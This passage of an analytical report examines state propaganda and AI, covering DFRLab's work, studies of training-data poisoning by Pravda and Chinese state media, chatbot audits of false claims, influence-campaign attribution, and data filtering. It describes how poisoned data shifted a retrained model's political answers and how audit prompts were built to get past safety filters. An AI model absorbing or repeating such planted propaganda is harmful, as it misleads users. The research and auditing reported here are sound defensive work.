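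Those results make DFRLab's claim that only a full retrain can fix a poisoned model look too strong, since ordinary later training removed most of the effect. But the models were very small by current standards, and a two-point difference could matter on a question that millions of people ask.

The best evidence that state propaganda changes a model's political answers comes from China. In a 2026 Nature study, *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues examined the Chinese-language part of a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was almost 24 percent.

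Waight and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model answered that China was a democratic country.

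Commercial models showed a similar slant. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in both languages, human judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. Messing, one of the study's co-authors, later repeated the main tests on current models and got much the same results.

This supports Brooking's general point that a government's view can enter a model through its training data, but it is weaker support for his fears about Pravda. The Chinese state controls a national media system that supplies much of the Chinese-language text on certain subjects, and it may not have been aiming at AI when it had this effect. Pravda's English pages add very little to a very large body of text. Waight and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how closely their extra training resembles what companies do.

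Smaller languages may be more vulnerable, as DFRLab suspected. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured the share of state media in a widely used collection of training data, counting independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. State media made up 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, compared with 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages and 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages. Most of the state media in Belarusian and Uyghur came from government-controlled outlets.

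Li and colleagues also found that controlled outlets' share of the English state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Most of the recent jump happened because independent outlets began to block crawlers. A government can thus increase its share of the training data without publishing anything new.

### How often chatbots repeat false claims

The most widely quoted figure on Pravda and chatbots comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that Pravda had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. According to the breakdown that Gizmodo quoted, they debunked the claims 48 percent of the time and gave no answer 18 percent of the time.

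A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a much lower rate. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Four of the 34 answers with a Pravda link used it to support the false claim, though about a third of the others presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

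The difference comes partly from the questions. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard, wrote three about well-known claims, and based five on obscure details that had appeared only in Pravda stories. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules. They also said it had mixed up claims that chatbots repeated with claims the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard did count debunks separately, so this criticism is hard to judge without the scoring rules. Neither audit measures how often ordinary users come across Russian propaganda, because both used questions about claims already known to be false.

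Alyukov and colleagues attributed the Pravda links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. None appeared in answers to familiar questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The researchers argued that if Pravda had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

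This is a good explanation of the links, but it doesn't rule out deliberate poisoning. A network that republishes everything will fill some gaps whether or not its operators are looking for them. Alyukov and colleagues replied that operators who wanted to exploit gaps would focus on obscure subjects, which Pravda does not do. Their audit also has little bearing on training, because a link shows what a chatbot fetched rather than what it had learned.

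A newer test suggests that chatbots handle such claims fairly well. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, the kind of quick correction that retrieval allows.

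All 15 stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. If Brooking was right about the two-year lag, they were too recent for the models to have learned them in training, so NPR's test cannot confirm or refute his prediction about older Pravda material.

### The Talarico video

The fake video of the Texas Senate nominee James Talarico is the clearest public example of what Brooking warned about. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the campaign behind the Zelenskyy stories. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

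The false claim was less than a day old, so the models almost certainly got it through retrieval rather than training, before any authoritative source had rebutted it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis and formerly directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thought it unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted chatbots or simply benefited from them.

Brooking was therefore right that propaganda would reach people through AI in 2026, and on a subject of wide public interest. But the case doesn't support his main reason for expecting it that year, which was that, after a lag, models would be trained on older propaganda. Training may still prove the more lasting problem, as he feared. To find out, researchers would have to test models whose training data includes material from 2024 and 2025, when Pravda was publishing most heavily.

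His point about auditing is largely fair. Tests like DFRLab's can detect when a model has memorised a passage, and Waight and colleagues found that commercial models had done so. But even when a test detects no memorisation, the material may still have influenced the model, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial systems.

### Relying on machines for judgment

In interviews that the Atlantic Council published in early 2026, Brooking raised a concern beyond propaganda, that people could come to rely on AI to predict the future and tell them how to live. He said AI may never be very good at prediction but may seem good enough that people hand the task over. They could then forget that humans built it from limited data at a particular moment. He feared a "recursive loop" in which people consider fewer and fewer possibilities because they consult a machine "that was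 only trained on what humans knew to be possible". He said he would see this as a tragedy however capable AI became.

He offered this as a possibility, without evidence that it was happening. Retrieval also makes chatbots less dependent on older information, since they can fetch a page published this morning, although the Talarico answers show that newer information can be worse. The danger he describes doesn't require a propagandist, but it would make a propagandist's work easier. In NPR's test, Meta AI wrongly told a user that a French magazine had reported thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. It added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which someone used to trusting the first answer might never read.

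## Exposing state campaigns and protecting elections

Brooking's main response to influence operations is to expose them. Investigators find a campaign, attribute it to whoever is behind it, and publish their evidence. A platform or government then acts on that evidence.

Investigators find campaigns by looking for signs of coordination, such as accounts that post identical text or all link to one site. They can mistake real activists for a fake network, since activists copy and paste too. To attribute a campaign, they need evidence that ties the accounts to an organisation, such as a platform's internal records. Without it, they may go by whose interests the messages serve and blame the wrong country. When they publish their findings, they need to include enough data for others to check the work, and the publicity can bring a small campaign more attention than it attracted on its own. Acting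 against a campaign requires the power to close accounts, seize web domains or impose sanctions, and these measures can penalise people who deceived nobody.

### Scoring the accusations

Brooking and his colleague Graham Brookie directed the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker, a public database of accusations of foreign interference. DFRLab's *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020) introduced it five weeks before that year's US election, with 65 cases involving 17 countries. Each claim's score was the number of statements, out of 18, that applied to it.

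| Part of the score | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 5 | For example, the accuser has no financial interest in the result and no tie to a political campaign |
| Objectivity | 3 | Neutral wording, an accurate headline, facts kept apart from argument |
| Evidence | 5 | For example, the claim names those responsible and puts the campaign's impact in context |
| Transparency | 5 | For example, others can get the data and repeat the work |

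DFRLab considered claims scoring 15 or more especially reliable and advised careful scrutiny of those scoring six or below. Two of the claims with the most impact on American news were among the least transparent. One was a vague February report that intelligence officials had told Bernie Sanders's campaign about Russian interference. In the other, unnamed officials said in May that foreign adversaries had infiltrated the George Floyd protests. Technology companies generally published better evidence than US agencies.

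The score measures how well an accuser has supported a claim, not whether the claim is true. A reputable accuser who writes neutrally could score eight points with no evidence, which is enough to avoid the tracker's warning.

DFRLab (2024) launched a second tracker under Brooking's oversight. It kept the 18 statements and added the Breakout Scale, devised by Ben Nimmo, a former fellow at the lab. A category one campaign stays within the community where it began, on a single platform. A campaign reaches category four when mainstream media cover it, and category six when it prompts a policy response or includes a call for violence. Journalists can see from a low category that they may be about to publicise something hardly anyone saw. But if newspapers cover a campaign only because researchers exposed it, that coverage could itself push the campaign up the scale.

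### Iran, 2020

Brooking and the journalist Suzanne Kianpour wrote the Atlantic Council's *Iranian digital influence efforts*, published in February 2020, a month after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. The security company FireEye had made the first major identification of the Iranian network in August 2018, and the platforms followed with their own. The paper combines the public analyses with DFRLab's archive of Iranian-run Facebook pages.

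The best evidence of Iranian state involvement came from the administrators of one group of pages, who had listed Iran as their location and IRIB, the state broadcaster, as their employer. Copied text also linked sites that claimed to be independent. One outlet reproduced a message to pilgrims from the website of Iran's Supreme Leader, and a site called britishleft.com ran it the same day. The timing of the Twitter activity is weaker evidence, because the nearly 8,000 Iranian accounts were busiest in mid-2015 and mid-2018, around the nuclear deal and the US withdrawal from it, when anyone interested in Iran had reason to post.

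Researchers at first attributed some of the Iranian tweets to Russia. Brooking and Kianpour thought Iran was easier to recognise because its accounts consistently promoted its foreign policy and usually slanted the truth rather than inventing stories. But sincere campaigners can hold the same views, and one network, with pages such as "Stop Killing Palestinian Children", blended in with real activists from 2010 until Facebook removed it in 2019. Brooking and Kianpour also wrote that the Facebook operation directly affected six million users. That figure adds up followers and group members, so it can count one person several times and doesn't measure how many people read the posts.

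The State Department's Global Engagement Center had funded the Iran Disinformation Project, which attacked American journalists as "pro-Iranian" without evidence. Brooking and Kianpour argued that this had damaged the credibility of the whole effort. They wanted the center to fund work that traced networks without editorialising, and to avoid hiring Iranian opposition groups. They recommended that the Director of National Intelligence attribute campaigns, because companies should not do such politically consequential work alone, and that a body under the Department of Homeland Security publicise them. They also called for regular State Department briefings for Iranians, and opposed using US-funded broadcasters for overt propaganda.

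They warned that Iran might interfere directly in the 2020 election, and it did. When a video about faking mail-in ballots circulated that autumn, the Director of National Intelligence attributed it to Iran within 48 hours, according to Lawfare.

AI plays no part in their account of the Iranian network. Its operators relied on copied articles, false identities and simple automated accounts.

### Moldova, 2025

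DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (2025) follows identical comments on Moldovan Facebook pages to a Telegram channel called "Forbidden Channel", created in October 2024. The investigators counted 15,284 comments linking to the channel over five months. The article's citation names only Victoria Olari, but DFRLab's staff page credits both Olari and Brooking.

| Platform | Accounts | Comments | Average per account |
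|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,338 | 6,095 | 1.4 |
| Telegram | 146 | 9,189 | 63 |

The comments attacked President Maia Sandu and the European Union and praised Ilan Shor, a convicted pro-Kremlin politician. They peaked in December, during an energy crisis. The evidence that the accounts were fake is strong. Many Telegram usernames were random strings with the same few prefixes, which suggests that someone had created them in bulk. One account posted 989 comments, almost 99 a day.

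The investigation is much weaker on attribution. It identifies who benefited but doesn't formally name a sponsor, and praise for Shor does not prove that Shor or Moscow paid for it. It also doesn't report how many people read the comments. On that evidence, the campaign would rank no higher than category two on the Breakout Scale, which covers messages that appear on several platforms without spreading further. DFRLab called the campaign well-resourced, but thousands of accounts that mostly posted only once may not have cost much. By 17 March 2025, most of the Facebook accounts had been removed by Meta or deleted.

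DFRLab found signs of automation but did not report any use of AI. The most common message appeared word for word only 95 times, so the operators must have used at least 160 different texts. Either a language model or one person working for an afternoon could have written them.

### American elections

Brooking has warned that suspicion of interference can itself do harm. In October 2019 Facebook suspended Instagram accounts that it linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. In the Washington Post article *Russians are meddling in the Democratic primary. Is anyone paying attention?* (2019), Brooking said the operation had reached about 147,000 American users and concentrated on Florida. He was troubled that it came during a crowded primary, because little was known about how foreign operations affect a contest within one party. He feared that both the interference and the suspicion of it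 would poison debate, and that President Trump would exploit them.

*As Russia makes 2020 play* (Nakashima, Romm and Stanley-Becker, 2019) reported that several of the Democratic campaigns the operation targeted learned of it only from Facebook's public announcement. An earlier private warning would have given them time to prepare. A Facebook official quoted by The Moscow Times (2019) said the accounts had struggled to attract followers because their operators worked so hard to avoid detection. The threat of removal can therefore limit a campaign before anyone finds it, though AI agents that open replacement accounts by themselves may weaken that effect.

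By election day in 2024, Brooking thought there had already been more foreign interference than in either 2016 or 2020. In the Atlantic Council's *What to know about foreign meddling in the US election* (2024), he cited fake bomb threats against polling places and a ten-million-dollar Russian effort to infiltrate far-right American media. The second tracker eventually covered more than 75 cases, according to DFRLab's *A look back at 2024*, but it counted accusations, which rise when more people are looking for interference.

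Brooking did not treat the volume of foreign disinformation as a measure of its effect. He said readers should judge it against the "far more viral, sophisticated, and dangerous" falsehoods that Americans spread among themselves. In the same guide, Brookie said the foreign efforts did not appear to have changed opinions or behaviour much. *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain Traction* (2024), from the Washington think tank FDD, had reached a similar conclusion a week earlier. Brooking's colleague Kenton Thibaut described Chinese operations that used generative AI, but Brooking did not mention the technology in his own remarks in the guide.

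Some evidence suggests that exposure and enforcement reduce a campaign's reach. DFRLab's *Iranian election interference* (2024) recounts that Iranian accounts Facebook removed in January 2019 had about two million followers, and that later Iranian networks had far fewer. The decline coincided with sanctions, seized domains and stricter platforms, but DFRLab did not claim that these caused it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) judged that exposing and disrupting fake networks helps but usually has a narrow impact, and urged more investment in local journalism and media literacy.

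Exposure achieves even less when a state publishes propaganda under its own name, because investigators have no hidden sponsor to reveal. Official Iranian accounts on X drew roughly 900 million views in the first fifty days of the 2026 conflict with Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back*.

### Companies, schools and the military

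According to CyberScoop's *Why we're still not ready for 'like-war'*, Singer and Brooking went beyond exposure in *LikeWar* and called for a more "holistic" response from companies, officials and experts. They thought it "unacceptable" that platforms took almost a year after the 2016 election to release data on the Russian operation. In an interview for that article, Singer alone proposed that companies do more red-teaming, in which staff play the attacker, to learn how someone could manipulate a platform without hacking it. The book also calls information literacy "a national security imperative", a line Library Journal recommended to librarians. Teaching people to check claims is slow, but it can help against open propaganda as well as covert campaigns.

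Brooking was one of several authors of the Defense Department's 2023 Cyber Strategy, which states the department's positions rather than his own and has little to do with persuasion. The unclassified *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) covers only cyberspace and expressly sets no policy for operations in the information environment, which the department covered in a separate *Strategy for Operations in the Information Environment* (2023). The summary does accuse Russia of trying to undermine confidence in US elections, and it credits the department with disrupting hostile cyber activity to defend them. It also commits the department to studying AI-driven cyber capabilities and developing principles for their responsible use.

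### Filtering what models learn

The audit Brooking contributed to in April 2026 found thousands of Pravda articles in Common Crawl. DFRLab proposed checking such archives for propaganda so that developers can remove it before training a model.

Filtering training data would work best against known sites. A developer can remove every page hosted at a listed Pravda address and compare texts to catch copies elsewhere, much as Brooking and Kianpour suggested for tracing Iranian propaganda. Filtering would miss new sites, stories reworded by AI, and false claims that real people repeat in their own words. It also would not affect claims that chatbots retrieve from the web, such as the Talarico accusation.

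DFRLab thought the problem was most serious for smaller developers and for those who make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers rely more on public archives and are less likely to check the data rigorously. A shared audit would save each of them the expense of doing its own. Open-weight models are also hard to correct, because users keep their downloaded copies. But a large company can release an open-weight model and still filter its data well, as Meta may have done with the model in the audit.

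DFRLab did not say who should decide what counts as propaganda, and its projects applied different standards. The election trackers left out RT's everyday output because RT publishes openly as a Russian state broadcaster, but the audit treated an RT article as contamination. A filter that removed only outlets with hidden state control would keep RT, while one that removed state-funded outlets could remove the BBC. Judging by the Nature study of Chinese state media, removing all state-scripted text would also remove a large share of the Chinese-language material on some political subjects.

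The most defensible filter would cover only sites with a published attribution, and the list would be public so that owners and developers could dispute it. But a model trained without propaganda may be worse at recognising it, so developers could label some of the material instead of deleting it. For now, each developer decides for itself. Brooking has published little on AI-specific law, and the audit proposes none.

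### The dispute over government involvement

Reviewing *LikeWar*, Swaney noted that the book said little about governments that try to combat "dangerous speech" in free societies. Such efforts later became the main objection to the field. Critics, including the attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana, argued that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove lawful posts by Americans. In their view, a government gets around the constitutional ban on censorship when it pays researchers to label speech or urges companies to delete it. The Supreme Court dismissed the states' case in 2024 for lack of standing, without ruling on whether the pressure was lawful.

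Defenders reply that attribution silences nobody, because people who learn that a foreign government is behind an account remain free to agree with it. This is a good defence of finding and exposing state campaigns, but a weaker defence of removing content. Facebook cited US sanctions when it deleted posts by Iranian users praising Soleimani in January 2020, as the Atlantic Council report notes, and users could lose these posts without hiding anything. The Iran Disinformation Project shows that public money can also pay for attacks on journalists.

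The Trump administration accepted the objection and ended much of the government's work against foreign influence campaigns. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, accusing it of censoring Americans. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Brooking and Kianpour had wanted the State Department and the intelligence director to do much of this work.

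The administration also suspended most foreign aid and put staff of USAID, the US aid agency, on leave. Between mid-February and mid-March 2025, Russian state-affiliated actors used the controversy to attack USAID in Moldova, according to DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors exploit USAID scrutiny to destabilize Moldova's pre-election landscape* (2025). Near-identical posts reached hundreds of thousands of Moldovans and cast doubt on the country's 2024 presidential election and its referendum on joining the European Union.

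US officials still talk to reporters about foreign campaigns, as they did in September 2026 about the Iranian and Chinese AI agents, but the public record now depends more on outside groups. In July 2026, ISD (2026), a research institute that studies extremism and authoritarianism, launched a tracker of Russian, Chinese and Iranian interference. Such groups can publish evidence, but they cannot seize domains or impose sanctions.
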